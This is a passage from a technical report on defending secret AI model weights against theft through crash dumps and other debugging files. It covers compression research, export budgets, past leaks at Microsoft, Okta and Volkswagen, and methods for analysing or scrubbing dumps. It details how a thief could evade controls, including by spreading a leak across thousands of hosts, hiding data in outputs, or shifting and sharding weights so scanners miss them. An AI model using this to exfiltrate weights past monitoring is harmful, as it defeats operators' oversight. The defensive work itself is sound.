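Brown and colleagues studied how small the weights can get if a thief is willing to repair the model after stealing it. Their main result is for Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained on a billion more tokens, compared with 7 trillion for the original, it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, down from 56.5. The researchers describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. A leading existing method, designed for models that have to run efficiently in compressed form, scored 23.5 per cent at the same size, no better than guessing.

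The result for a larger model is weaker. Qwen2-7B scored 70.5 before compression, 65.5 at 3 bits, 61.2 at 2.26 bits and 48.5 at 1.5 bits. At 2.26 and 3 bits, the existing method did about as well. The researchers gave this model only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one got, so a thief with more computing power might do better. It's also possible that the 1.5-billion-parameter result doesn't carry over to larger models.

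Brown and colleagues argue that larger models may be easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might go down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They measured only the average difference between the compressed weights and the originals. They lacked the computing resources to run full evaluations of the Llama 3 models, so it is unknown whether the 0.1-bit version could answer questions. The figure is a guess about quality, but dismissing it would be unsafe because most secret models are larger than any they tested.

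The paper's ratios are relative to 16-bit weights. Large 4 already comes in 8 bits, so going to 1.15 bits shrinks it about 7-fold, not 14-fold. In the table below, the first four rows give stored sizes, with the 8-bit size rounded to the formula's value. The sizes in the last two rows are the researchers' bits per parameter multiplied by 1.05 trillion parameters. All the times are calculated.

| Version of Large 4 | Size | Time at 100 GB a day | Time at 1 GB a day | Evidence that it still works |
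|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 10.5 days | 1,050 days | Official version |
| 4 bits | 610 GB | 6.1 days | 610 days | Official version |
| "2-bit" community file | 302 GB | 3 days | 302 days | No public measure of the loss |
| "1-bit" community file | 233 GB | 2.3 days | 233 days | No public measure of the loss |
| 1.15 bits | 151 GB | 1.5 days | 151 days | Small loss on a model 700 times smaller |
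| 0.1 bits | 13 GB | 3 hours | 13 days | Closeness of the numbers only, on a model 15 times smaller |

A defender can retrain a model to make its weights slightly harder to compress. Brown and colleagues did this with a small model and increased the difficulty by 3 to 10 per cent. With that increase, the 1.5 days in the 1.15-bit row would become at most 1.7, so limits on traffic matter far more.

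### A total for the whole fleet

A per-file size limit does not cap the total data sent out unless the number of files is also limited. With a limit of 100 MB per file, Large 4 at 8 bits fits into 10,500 files. If 10,000 servers leaked it together, as in the theft that Rinberg and colleagues describe, each would send 105 MB, or about one file at the limit. Every host would look normal, and the whole model would be out within a day. A daily allowance for each host has the same weakness, because 1,000 hosts with 1 GB each can send out 1 TB a day.

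A daily limit on total exports from all hosts is much better, but it only limits the rate. At 1 GB a day, 365 GB leaves in a year, more than a "2-bit" copy of Large 4. The operator therefore has to base the limit on the model's useful life. If the model should stay secret for a year and 151 GB is the smallest copy worth stealing, the fleet may export 413 MB a day. If the 0.1-bit guess were right, the limit would be 36 MB a day. Both limits assume that the thief gets everything exported and that an incomplete model is worthless, and the second assumption has not really been tested.

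The total also has to include the model's answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief controls up to 200,000 accounts on a service with 100 million users and can hide stolen data in up to a tenth of what those accounts receive. For a service that produces only text, this comes to 0.6 GB a day. A diagnostic allowance of 100 GB a day is about 170 times larger, so on such a service the debugging files would be by far the easiest way to get the weights out.

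The comparison changes for services that also generate images or speech. If each user also receives one image a day, the same assumptions give about 31 GB, and adding half an hour of generated speech raises this to about 600 GB. A strict budget for debugging files would then achieve little unless the operator also kept the speech software away from the hosts that hold the weights. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest a separate limit on transfers between the model's servers and the systems that assemble the final output.

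Slowing a theft helps only if someone detects it before it finishes. The paper assigns a probability *p* of detection to each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At the researchers' assumed rate of 0.1 per cent a day, a theft succeeds about 99 per cent of the time if it takes 10.5 days, 90 per cent if it takes 105 days, and 35 per cent if it takes 1,050 days. Raising the daily chance of detection to 1 per cent has about the same effect as making the theft ten times longer. For short thefts, tightening the budget or improving monitoring does little unless the change is large.

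One limitation the researchers list is that the rule ignores the higher chance of detecting a more active thief. They add that compression takes computing time on the compromised server, which a defender might notice.

A long theft also gives the defender time to change the weights before it finishes. Brown and colleagues tested a scheme that periodically rewrites parts of the weights so that the model's output stays exactly the same but fragments taken at different times no longer fit together. An attacker could undo the change for a single layer with little effort. Undoing it across the full model looked much harder in their test, so the scheme may be useful, but they prefer a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records which data centre or server a copy came from and when. The watermark does not stop a leak, but an operator could use it to identify which host's dump had escaped.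 It survived ordinary further training. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it, and lossy compression at around 1 bit might well damage it.

### What the limits cost

Most findings from a dump take up little space. In one of You's examples, the driver's log of a GPU fault gives the type of error, the position on the chip, the faulty routine and the name of the dump file in about 550 characters. Even the strictest budget above, 36 MB a day, could hold about 65,000 logs of that length, and 1 GB could hold almost two million.

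A GPU dump made with every size-reducing flag switched on still contains compiled code and the registers, which hold a few tens of megabytes on a large GPU. If such a dump is roughly 30 MB for a fully busy chip, a limit of 36 MB a day allows one for the entire fleet, 413 MB allows 13, and 1 GB allows 33. An allocation record with half a million entries contains no weights, but at about 2 GB it exceeds all three limits. A limit low enough to give real protection therefore leaves ample room for text but allows dumps only by exception, so most dumps have to stay inside the protected zone.

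Operators can also enforce a limit badly, by cutting off a file at the maximum size. In a Linux core dump written in address order, the cut usually removes the main thread's stack, which has one of the highest addresses, and leaves the processor registers at the start. An engineer can then see where the program stopped, but often not which calls led there. The truncated file may still be mostly weights, so refusing the whole file is usually better.

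If the size limit applies only at the boundary of the protected zone, a dump too large to export can stay inside in full, where engineers can examine it. This requires storage space inside the zone. If the limit applies when the host writes the dump, the evidence is lost for good, because the server restarts and the same fault may not occur again for weeks.

Honest engineers will also work around a per-file limit. Someone with a 131 GB dump and a 100 MB limit can split the file into about 1,300 parts with a standard command, and many upload tools split large files automatically. Every part would pass a check on individual files. A fleet-wide limit of 1 GB a day would stop the transfer after ten parts. A sensible monitoring rule would also add up file sizes by host and by crash, so that somebody asks the engineer about the transfer before it reaches the daily limit.

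One bad software update can use up a limit on the total. If a thousand hosts crash together and each sends a 30 MB dump, the dumps add up to 30 GB and exhaust the limit just when engineers need it most. An intruder could cause the same thing on purpose. Most of the dumps would come from the same fault, so the operator can group crashes by the faulty routine and let out one dump per group. A small reserve that only incident managers can release would help with any other dumps the engineers need.

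During a customer-visible outage, someone will ask for the limit to be lifted. A single full dump of one GPU running Large 4 uses 131 days of a 1 GB daily budget, and dumps of all eight GPUs use 1,050 days, enough for the entire 8-bit model. An exception for one crash can therefore let out as much data as the theft the limit exists to prevent. If the operator grants one anyway, it should name the file, size, destination and expiry time, and the bytes should count against the total. Otherwise the raised limit will probably still be in place months after the outage.

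## Incidents in which debugging files exposed secrets

The best-known case of a crash dump leaving a protected network during debugging involves a cryptographic key, not a model. In September 2023 Microsoft said a dump had probably carried the key to a place where intruders could reach it. Six months later it corrected that account, and the dump's role is now a theory without direct evidence. The cases at Okta and Volkswagen are less famous but better established, because investigators know which files leaked.

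### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is for the rest of the session. The service signs each token with a secret number called a signing key so that its other systems can recognise forgeries. Anyone with a copy of the key can forge tokens in other people's names.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group broke into Microsoft's email service in May and June 2023. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board, a US government panel that studied major breaches, considers it affiliated with the Chinese government. Using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016, the group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000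 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft's mistakes made the key far more useful. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in the checks, business mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with it. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was replacing consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so that year after the process led to a large outage, and had no alarm for old keys.

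The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium licence that logged every access to a mailbox, and its staff had written an alert for unusual access. They told Microsoft on 16 June, and according to the Board's timeline Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. The group then switched to phishing almost immediately.

### The crash dump account and its correction

Microsoft published its explanation of how the group got the key, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, on 6 September 2023. According to this report, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and left a dump of the crashed process. Microsoft's dumps are supposed to leave out sensitive data, but a race condition (a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order) allowed the key to stay in this one, and Microsoft's systems did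 not detect it.

Engineers then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Microsoft said this was consistent with its standard debugging process. A credential scan there also missed the key. Some time after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the group taking the file, so it described theft through this account as the "most probable mechanism" by which the group got the key.

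On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft had used "standard" debugging process to mean only that its rules at the time did not forbid moving a dump out, so a dump could have been moved. Its process now prohibits removing such material from production.

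In September, Microsoft attributed the failure to remove sensitive data to a race condition, which it listed among the faults it had fixed. After the correction to that explanation, nothing explains how the key would have got into the dump. The remaining fault is that a file that belonged inside the secure environment could leave it. That fault is also more relevant to model weights, because a full GPU core dump contains them by design.

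Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment, and that the group then accessed it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account. This version no longer requires a crash dump, since a log or test file could also have carried the key.

### What the Board established

The Board found that Microsoft had no logs or other evidence showing that the key had been in a crash dump or had been taken out in one. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses about the theft. Some were unlikely, such as a quantum computer that could break the encryption, or an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it.

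Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that its September account was inaccurate. By then, according to the Board, Microsoft considered the dump theory no more probable than the others. This is hard to reconcile with the March correction, in which Microsoft still put forward a leading hypothesis involving a debugging environment. Microsoft also called the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers had been left with the impression that Microsoft knew the cause and had fixed it.

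The evidence for the intrusion into the engineer's account is better. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. The group used the engineer's access to enter Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks this intrusion led to the 2023 attack, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence of a link.

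| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 forged tokens with a Microsoft key from 2016 | Established |
| The group was inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 | Established, on Microsoft's evidence |
| Microsoft's rules once allowed dumps to leave the signing environment | Microsoft acknowledges it |
| The signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a dump | Stated by Microsoft and not withdrawn |
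| A dump contained the key | Hypothesis; Microsoft has found no such dump |
| The group took the key from the debugging environment | Hypothesis; no logs exist |

The claim that a crash dump leaked a key in the Storm-0558 case comes from an account that Microsoft later corrected. The case still shows that Microsoft had no rule against moving dumps out of its isolated production network until after a serious breach.

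### Session tokens in Okta's support files

Okta runs sign-in systems for other companies. To troubleshoot a problem, its support staff ask the customer for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. Okta (2023) warned that these recordings can contain session tokens, which an attacker can use to impersonate the user.

Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access to the company's support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder reached files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from those files to take over sessions at five of the customers. The intruder got in through a service account, an account meant for software, that had permission to view support cases. An employee had saved its password in a personal Google account while using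 a work laptop, and Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password from that Google account or from the employee's personal device.

Two customers reported suspicious activity before Okta noticed it, the password manager company 1Password on 29 September and the security company BeyondTrust on 2 October. Okta investigated for 14 days without seeing the downloads, although its support system had logged them. The system records one type of event when someone opens a file from within a support case and another when someone opens it from the general list of files. Okta's staff searched the logs tied to cases, but the intruder had used the list.

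On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that led it to the missing events. The log still lacked the intruder's final hours, and Okta found more stolen files on 19 October. Okta later added in an update, *October Customer Support Security Incident*, that the intruder had also downloaded a report of names and email addresses.

Once a company sends a vendor a debugging bundle, the file's safety depends on the vendor's accounts and logs, which the company usually cannot inspect. A download log is of little use to either company if it covers only one way of opening a file.

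### A heap dump at Volkswagen's software company

In December 2024, Flüpke and Kreil described a leak of Volkswagen customer data at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. The leak began with a heap dump, a copy of a running program's working memory, from Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad. Their talk, *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is parked"), lists as Volkswagen's first mistake that nobody had switched off a debugging address on a web server. The address returned the dump to anyone who requested it.

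The dump held the credentials for Cariad's Amazon storage, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, which cites the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. The journalist Philipp Steevens adds that it also held IDs and secrets for Volkswagen's identity service. Volkswagen told *Der Spiegel* that getting to the data took a very complex process with several stages. Flüpke and Kreil mocked this claim, since a standard tool that prints the readable text in any file had been enough to find the secrets.

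The storage contained 9.5 TB of status messages from cars, with locations for 807,357 vehicles. For 468,721 of them, the coordinates were accurate to about 10 centimetres, enough to follow one driver to work, the shops and the children's school. Techzine reports that Cariad received the warning on 26 November 2024 and acted within a day. Flüpke and Kreil say that Volkswagen nevertheless forgot to disable one of the compromised passwords. Cariad told *Der Spiegel* that it had no sign of access by anyone besides the Chaos Computer Club, the hackers' association that reported the problem.

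The dump contained no car data. Similarly, a dump from a small service near an inference host might contain no weights but still include the password to the storage that holds them. Someone who found it could download the model directly from storage, bypassing any cap on each inference host's traffic. A rule that sorts diagnostic files by whether they contain weights would also miss this dump. An operator needs a separate check for credentials, and the storage should refuse requests from outside the protected zone even when the password is correct.

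### Flaws in the programs that handle core dumps

A core dump that stays on the host still has to be protected from the host's other users. By default, only the administrator account, root, can read the dumps that systemd's handler stores. Qualys (2025), a security company, found race conditions that broke this protection in two handlers: Apport, which Ubuntu uses, and systemd's own, the default on Fedora and recent Red Hat systems.

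The flaws let someone with an ordinary account read the core dump of a SUID program, one that runs with its owner's rights (often root's) no matter who starts it. Qualys demonstrated this by obtaining the password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords, from a dump of the program that checks users' passwords.

According to Qualys, the Apport flaw affected every Ubuntu release since 16.04, released in 2016. Debian was safe by default only because it installs no core dump handler. Ubuntu released fixes. On 2 June, it amended *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* (2025) to warn that the systemd flaw could also affect Ubuntu machines whose administrators had replaced Apport with systemd's handler.

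Administrators who could not update immediately could change a kernel setting to stop SUID programs from producing core dumps. Qualys warned that this would prevent engineers from analysing crashes in those programs and in services that start as root and then drop root privileges.

A model server is not normally a SUID program, so these flaws would probably not have exposed its dump. This is less certain for a server that starts as root and then drops to a lesser account, because the same kernel setting covers it. The flaws show that file permissions on a dump are only as reliable as the handler that sets them, which is a privileged program that runs on every crash. A bug of this kind cannot expose the weights if the server has excluded them at capture, for example with MADV_DONTDUMP.

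### How keys differ from weights

All these cases involve keys, tokens or passwords, so their lessons don't apply directly to weights. The most obvious difference is size. A common 2,048-bit RSA signing key takes up less than 2 KB, while the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is more than 500 million times larger. Even the strictest export budget calculated for that model, 36 MB a day, would let out 18,000 keys daily. Egress limits therefore don't protect keys, and a defender has to find them by scanning file contents. Microsoft's March 2024 correction acknowledged limitations in its scanning tools. A 131 GB dump from one GPU would look suspicious from its size alone.

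However, the size of model weights helps protect them only if the operator has an alarm on the volume of outgoing data and someone responds to it. The 9.5 TB of Volkswagen data was nine times the size of that copy of Large 4, yet Cariad closed the hole only after the Chaos Computer Club told it about the problem.

The owner of a stolen key is much better off than the owner of stolen model weights, because they can revoke the key. After Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, the group's forged tokens stopped working. Okta revoked the tokens in the stolen files the same day it identified them. Invalidating the key also helped Microsoft's investigators, because Microsoft's own systems had stopped signing with it and any later token signed with it had to come from the intruders.

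The owner of stolen weights cannot revoke them, because the copy works without the owner's permission. The loss becomes less serious only as newer models make the stolen model obsolete.

Keys are also easier than weights to keep out of memory. By September 2024, Microsoft had moved its token signing keys into hardware security modules and an isolated part of Windows, and had automated their replacement, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). A hardware security module signs data on request without releasing the key, so a crash dump of the software that calls it doesn't contain the key. Weights can't be kept out of memory this way while the GPU is computing with them.

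Microsoft has also been moving its signing services into confidential virtual machines, a form of trusted execution environment. It says it has moved about 95 per cent of the signing machines for business accounts. Confidential virtual machines can also protect model weights, but a program running inside one can read its own memory unencrypted and, if it crashes, can write that memory to a dump in the same form.

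The Board recommends that cloud companies replace their keys automatically and often, for example every month. If Microsoft had done so, a key stolen in 2021 would not have worked in 2023. Replacing a model costs far more than replacing a key and does not disable the stolen copy, so nearly all the protection for weights has to work before the dump leaves the host.

### The missing case

A news search covering 2025 and 2026 found no report of model weights leaving an organisation in a crash dump, memory snapshot, trace or support bundle. It was a single narrow search and could easily have missed a case described only in a technical blog or court filing.

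The closest case involves Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), a flaw in the code that reads model files let an attacker read parts of the server's memory over the network without logging in. The flaw, which the security company Cyera named "Bleeding Llama", probably affected more than 300,000 servers. The memory could include passwords for other services, the operator's instructions to the model and other users' conversations. The attacker could then make the server upload this data to an outside machine, disguised as an ordinary model.

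The flaw did not involve a diagnostic file, and the article does not list weights among the data at risk. Most Ollama servers probably run models that anyone can download, so an attacker would gain little by stealing their weights. But the flaw shows that an intruder may be able to read an inference server's memory without waiting for a crash.

Another 2026 case shows that criminals already look for weights. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes malware that searches a server's disks for model files and encrypts them for ransom. It selects files by about 180 file extensions, including those of the common weight formats. Researchers at the security company Sysdig found no function for sending data out and saw no sign of theft, though they observed only one attack. The article names no dump formats, so the malware might well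 have left a copy of the weights inside a core dump untouched.

The significance of the lack of reported cases depends on how likely a theft through a dump is to become public. If half of such thefts come to light, investigators trace a fifth of those to a dump, and companies publish half of what they trace, each theft has a 5 per cent chance of being reported. The chance of seeing no reports would then be about 60 per cent after ten thefts (0.95^10) and about 8 per cent after fifty. These percentages are guesses, but with similar ones the lack of reports is decent evidence against dozens of thefts and very weak evidence against a few. Even a few would be serious, because only a small number of companies have secret models worth stealing.

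The Microsoft case suggests that the guesses are, if anything, generous. The intrusion came to light because the group used the key on a customer's mail system and the customer had paid for detailed logs. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines leaves no such trace. Microsoft knew that someone had stolen its key and had several teams investigate, but it still could not determine how the key was taken. A company whose weights were stolen might likewise announce the theft and never learn that a dump was involved.

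Accidental exposure is even less likely to reach the news. If an engineer copies a full GPU core dump to a workstation and deletes it a week later, the weights have left the protected zone, but there is no theft to report. Operators can learn more about such exposure by checking the sizes and dates of dumps on their own shared drives, workstations and open support tickets than by reading about published incidents. Any file about as large as one GPU's share of a model deserves a closer look.

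## Analysis on the host and scrubbing in deployed systems

Large dumps often end up in shared storage because companies set up their crash tools to send them there. A few operators have publicly described their arrangements, which range from collecting every dump centrally to running servers that produce no dumps. None of the accounts covers dumps from a server that holds a secret model, so the lessons for weights have to come from systems designed for databases, operating system kernels and users' private data.

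### Where large operators send their dumps

*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, an OpenAI database that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected data sources. When Rockset crashes, it logs a stack trace and uploads the core dump to central storage in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Engineers first studied a few dumps closely, without success. They then had ChatGPT write a script that downloaded only the beginning of each dump, read the processor registers and sorted the crashes by type.

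The engineers ran the script on every production dump from the previous year and found two unrelated faults. A processor in one physical machine miscalculated, and the open-source library libunwind had an 18-year-old bug.

OpenAI's engineers could do this analysis only because they had kept a year of dumps, which is a reason not to delete dumps quickly. But their script used very little of each file, and they later added the registers to the ordinary crash log so that they can spot the hardware fault again without a dump. An operator with secret weights could write a similar small record on the host at each crash, keep the records for years and delete the dumps after days. However, the operator would have to guess in advance which values will matter, and OpenAI's engineers had learned what to look for from complete dumps.

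Meta analyses kernel crash dumps on the machines that produced them. Poenaru's *Scaling Kernel Monitoring @ Meta* describes how this works across millions of hosts. A crashed host saves its memory to a local disk. After the next successful start, a program on the host works through any unprocessed dumps, adds function names to the addresses and logs the result. Separately, each kernel sends its error messages over the network as text, about one message per host per day.

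Meta's tools group crashes by a hash of the stack trace and don't automatically notify engineers of crashes below a minimum frequency. Poenaru doesn't present the design as a security measure, and Meta probably chose it mainly to avoid moving so much memory. One of the tools on the host is drgn, Meta's own debugger. According to Meta's *drgn* (2021), it can read either a kernel dump or the running kernel, and when it reads the running kernel there is no file to protect.

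Collectors for Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run containers across a cluster of machines, usually move each dump off the machine as fast as they can. Red Hat's *A guide to core dump handling in OpenShift* recommends running an agent with privileged access on every machine to watch for new dumps and send them to storage outside the cluster. IBM's *Core Dump Handler*, the tool Red Hat suggests, packs each dump and details of its container into a zip file on the local disk, then uploads it. IBM warns that the dumps can contain sensitive information.

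A request in Red Hat's issue tracker reports that customers want the platform to collect and export dumps, because a container may restart on a different machine and its owner often has no access to the machine where it crashed. But on a cluster that serves a secret model, such a collector would copy weights out of the protected zone whenever a crash left them in the dump, without anyone having decided to export them. The collection agent also adds another privileged program to each inference host.

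OpenStack's *Kubernetes Pod Core Dump Handler* allows separate settings for each pod, the small group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. An operator could use it to keep model servers' dumps local and collect everything else. The settings are part of the pod's description, so anyone who can edit it can change where the dumps go.

### Analysing a dump on the host

On-host analysis runs the tools on the host, so the dump stays there. No operator seems to have published such a procedure for a model server. The four steps described here start from Meta's practice, but most of the detail is unsourced reasoning.

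The first step is to write the dump to an encrypted disk on the host. Encryption protects the file if someone removes the disk or copies it in a backup, but not against an administrator logged in while the disk is unlocked. If the key exists only in the host's memory, a restart makes the dump permanently unreadable. That suits a crash of the model server, since the host keeps running. A kernel crash forces a restart, so Meta's method of reading the dump afterwards would need a key from a security chip or a key server.

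Next, the analysis needs symbols, a table that matches addresses in the program to function names and source lines. The operator can copy the symbols and a debugger to the host. A debugger there also makes it easy to read the live server's memory, so it should run in a separate container with access to the dump but not to the server or the network.

Memfault's *Linux Coredumps (Part 3)* describes an alternative for small connected devices. The device unwinds the call stack and sends out only the address of each call, and another computer looks up the function names. This keeps the debugger and symbols off the device, but the device must record exactly which build of the program crashed.

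In the third step, a program releases a short text report with the type of fault, the function names and a few registers. On an ordinary server processor, the 16 general-purpose registers and the instruction pointer take up 136 bytes. The report should omit the vector registers, which processors use for arithmetic on many numbers at once, because they can hold up to 2 KB of data that may include weights or customers' data. It should also omit the contents of text arguments, which may include a prompt. At 10 KB each, 3,600 reports a day would fit within the strictest export budget calculated for Mistral Large 4, 36 MB a day.

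Finally, the host deletes the dump after a fixed time, perhaps a week. Deleting a file on a flash disk doesn't reliably erase it, so encrypting each dump with its own key and then destroying the key is safer.

Full dumps can fill a disk quickly. The server with eight 80 GB cards considered earlier writes 576 GB if full dumps are enabled and all its GPUs fault at once. If it restarts and fails again every ten minutes, it writes 83 TB a day. The host can avoid this by grouping crashes by stack trace, as Meta does, and keeping only the first dump in each group.

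Host downtime is a bigger obstacle. According to Poenaru, Meta's automatic repair system treats saving a lot of memory to spinning disks as an outage and may reboot the host before the dump is complete. Saving 2 TB of memory would take almost three hours at an assumed 200 MB per second, and 17 minutes at 2 GB per second. Leaving out the weights and other programs' memory removes most of that wait.

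The stack trace won't be enough for every bug, and sometimes only a driver specialist or an employee of the GPU maker can solve the problem. The operator can give that person a supervised remote session inside the protected zone that shows the debugger's text but allows no file transfer. At one 4 KB screen per second, copying a 131 GB dump this way would take more than a year.

If the vendor insists on a file, a dump made with random weights may be enough. That leaves faults that appear only with the real weights and need the vendor's own equipment to diagnose. For these, the operator has to either export a dump, under whatever approval rules it has, or leave the bug unsolved. Meta already accepts that a few rare crashes in its kernels will go unexplained.

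### Scrubbing a dump after capture

Scrubbing removes the weights from a finished dump so that the rest can leave the protected zone. Companies have long scanned files for passwords and keys in a similar way, but none seems to have published results for a scrubber that looks for model weights. The estimates in this part, including the table, therefore come from reasoning and arithmetic, not tests.

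The simplest way to scrub a dump is to delete whole regions of memory. A core dump begins with a table that lists each block of memory by address and size, so a tool can delete every block larger than, for example, 64 MB. On a model server, that would remove most weights, along with large arrays an engineer may want to see. It would miss weights in small blocks, such as the buffers a loader uses to read a file piece by piece. In a GPU core dump, weights and the conversation cache can share the same large blocks of memory, so a tool would need the server's allocation records to separate them.

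Hash matching looks for weights that the operator already knows. A hash is a short number computed from a block of data, and identical blocks always have the same hash. The operator cuts its weight files into 4,096-byte blocks and stores an 8-byte hash of each. For the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4, this comes to 256 million hashes, or about 2 GB. The scanner hashes the dump in the same way and deletes every block whose hash matches a stored one. The chance that even one unrelated block in a 131 GB dump matches by accident is about 1 in 2,000.

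Hash matching can fail because blocks in memory may not line up with blocks in the file. If a tensor starts 100 bytes further along, every hash changes. The scanner can solve this by moving along the dump one byte at a time, and some hashes take little compute to update at each step.

Splitting the model over several GPUs can also make the scanner miss weights. For example, a matrix row of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 16 KB. If the server cuts each row into eight strips, every GPU gets 2 KB of each row. A dump from one GPU then has no unbroken piece of the original as long as a 4 KB block, so the scanner finds nothing even though an eighth of the matrix is there.

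The operator can hash the weights as they are stored in a loaded server's memory, once for each model, number format and way of splitting them. Any later conversion, such as a switch from 8 bits to 4, changes the bytes, so the hashes no longer match.

A randomness test needs no list. It measures the entropy of a block, roughly the number of bits of information in each byte. Encrypted data is close to the maximum of 8, and English text is usually between 4 and 5. Weights in bfloat16 are less random than encrypted data because only one of the two bytes in each number is almost random. The other holds the sign and most of the exponent and takes only a few common values. For normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the calculated entropy is about 6.2 bits per byte.

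A scanner that flags data above 7.5 bits of entropy per byte, a sensible threshold for finding encrypted files, would therefore miss 16-bit weights. A better test would measure odd and even bytes separately and flag blocks where only one of the two looks random. It would also flag the conversation cache, which has the same format, and this is useful because customers' conversations shouldn't leave the host either.

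| Weights in the dump | Dropping blocks above 64 MB | Matching hashes of the weight file | Randomness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in a large block | Removes them | Finds them | Finds them if it treats the two bytes separately |
| Same copy, shifted by some bytes | Removes them | Misses them unless the scanner moves byte by byte | As above |
| Narrow strips for one of several GPUs | Removes them if the block is large | Misses them | As above |
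| Copy in another number format | Removes them if the block is large | Misses them | Depends on the format |
| A few hundred bytes in a small buffer | Misses them | Misses them | Too little data to judge |
| Numbers printed as text | Misses them in small blocks | Misses them | Misses them |

None of these methods offers much protection against deliberate theft, because an intruder can choose what form the weights take. They are more useful against accidental leaks, where the dump holds the weights in the form the server uses.

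Excluding the weights at capture is safer than scrubbing them afterwards because the file never contains them. A scrubber needs the complete dump first, so somebody can copy it before scrubbing finishes. If the collector uploads before scrubbing, the complete dump also reaches shared storage. A scrubber also fails silently. Microsoft acknowledged limitations in its credential scanning after the Storm-0558 intrusion. A failure in the settings that exclude GPU memory is easier to detect, because the dump grows from tens of megabytes to tens of gigabytes and a simple size check will catch it.

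The contents of excluded memory can't be recovered later, and old drivers may ignore the exclusion flags, so scanning is still useful as a second check. If the scanner finds anything, the operator should block the export of the whole file, because deleting only the matching blocks would release any weights the scanner missed.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, so that engineers would have no way to look inside a running server. An iPhone or Mac sends a request to PCC when it needs a larger model than it can run itself. Apple says it aims to keep the user's data from everyone else, including its own staff.

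Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that administrators debugging an outage in an ordinary cloud service can log in with very broad rights, and that it is extremely hard to limit what they then do. An administrator backing up data from a live server might copy users' data by mistake, and criminals try to steal administrators' accounts.

A PCC server therefore has no remote shell, interactive debugger or other tools that debugging requires, and staff cannot enable a developer mode or load extra software while it runs, even to fix an outage. It also has no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance, in a fixed structure, can leave the server, after several independent layers of review. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the program splunkloggingd, whose source code Apple has published, filters outgoing logs.

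The server also generates new random encryption keys for its data disk at each restart and does not save the old ones, so a file left on that disk after a crash would be unreadable after the next start. Meta's practice of reading kernel dumps after a restart wouldn't work there, so Apple gives up some evidence in return for privacy.

Engineers can still debug the same software elsewhere. Apple offers outside researchers a version of PCC that runs in a virtual machine on a Mac, where they can modify and debug the software and send requests to demonstration models. Apart from the kernel and the start-up process, the software runs as it does on a real server. Like a test with random weights, debugging in the virtual machine can miss faults that depend on the real model. It can also miss faults that appear only under heavy traffic. Apple gives no figures on how often this happens or how much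 longer repairs take.

Apple protects the model files in Private Cloud Compute (PCC) against changes, but this doesn't stop anyone from reading them, and PCC isn't designed to keep weights secret. In practice, a server that can send out only short, predefined logs would still block nearly every diagnostic file large enough to leak a meaningful amount of the weights. But the reviewers who approve new log fields look for personal data, and a field containing numbers from the model's layers could pass their review.

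Apple's rewards for outside researchers also focus on users' data, though Apple promises to consider any security problem with a significant effect on PCC. The rewards include up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure through a configuration error. An operator who copied the design to protect weights would have to add the secrecy of the weights to the review rules.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the ban on privileged access also applies to the new servers, which use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple requires the host's own software to meet its rules, rather than relying on hardware isolation alone. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of this host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Not all the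 protections were in place at launch. Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

### An audit of Google's crash dumps

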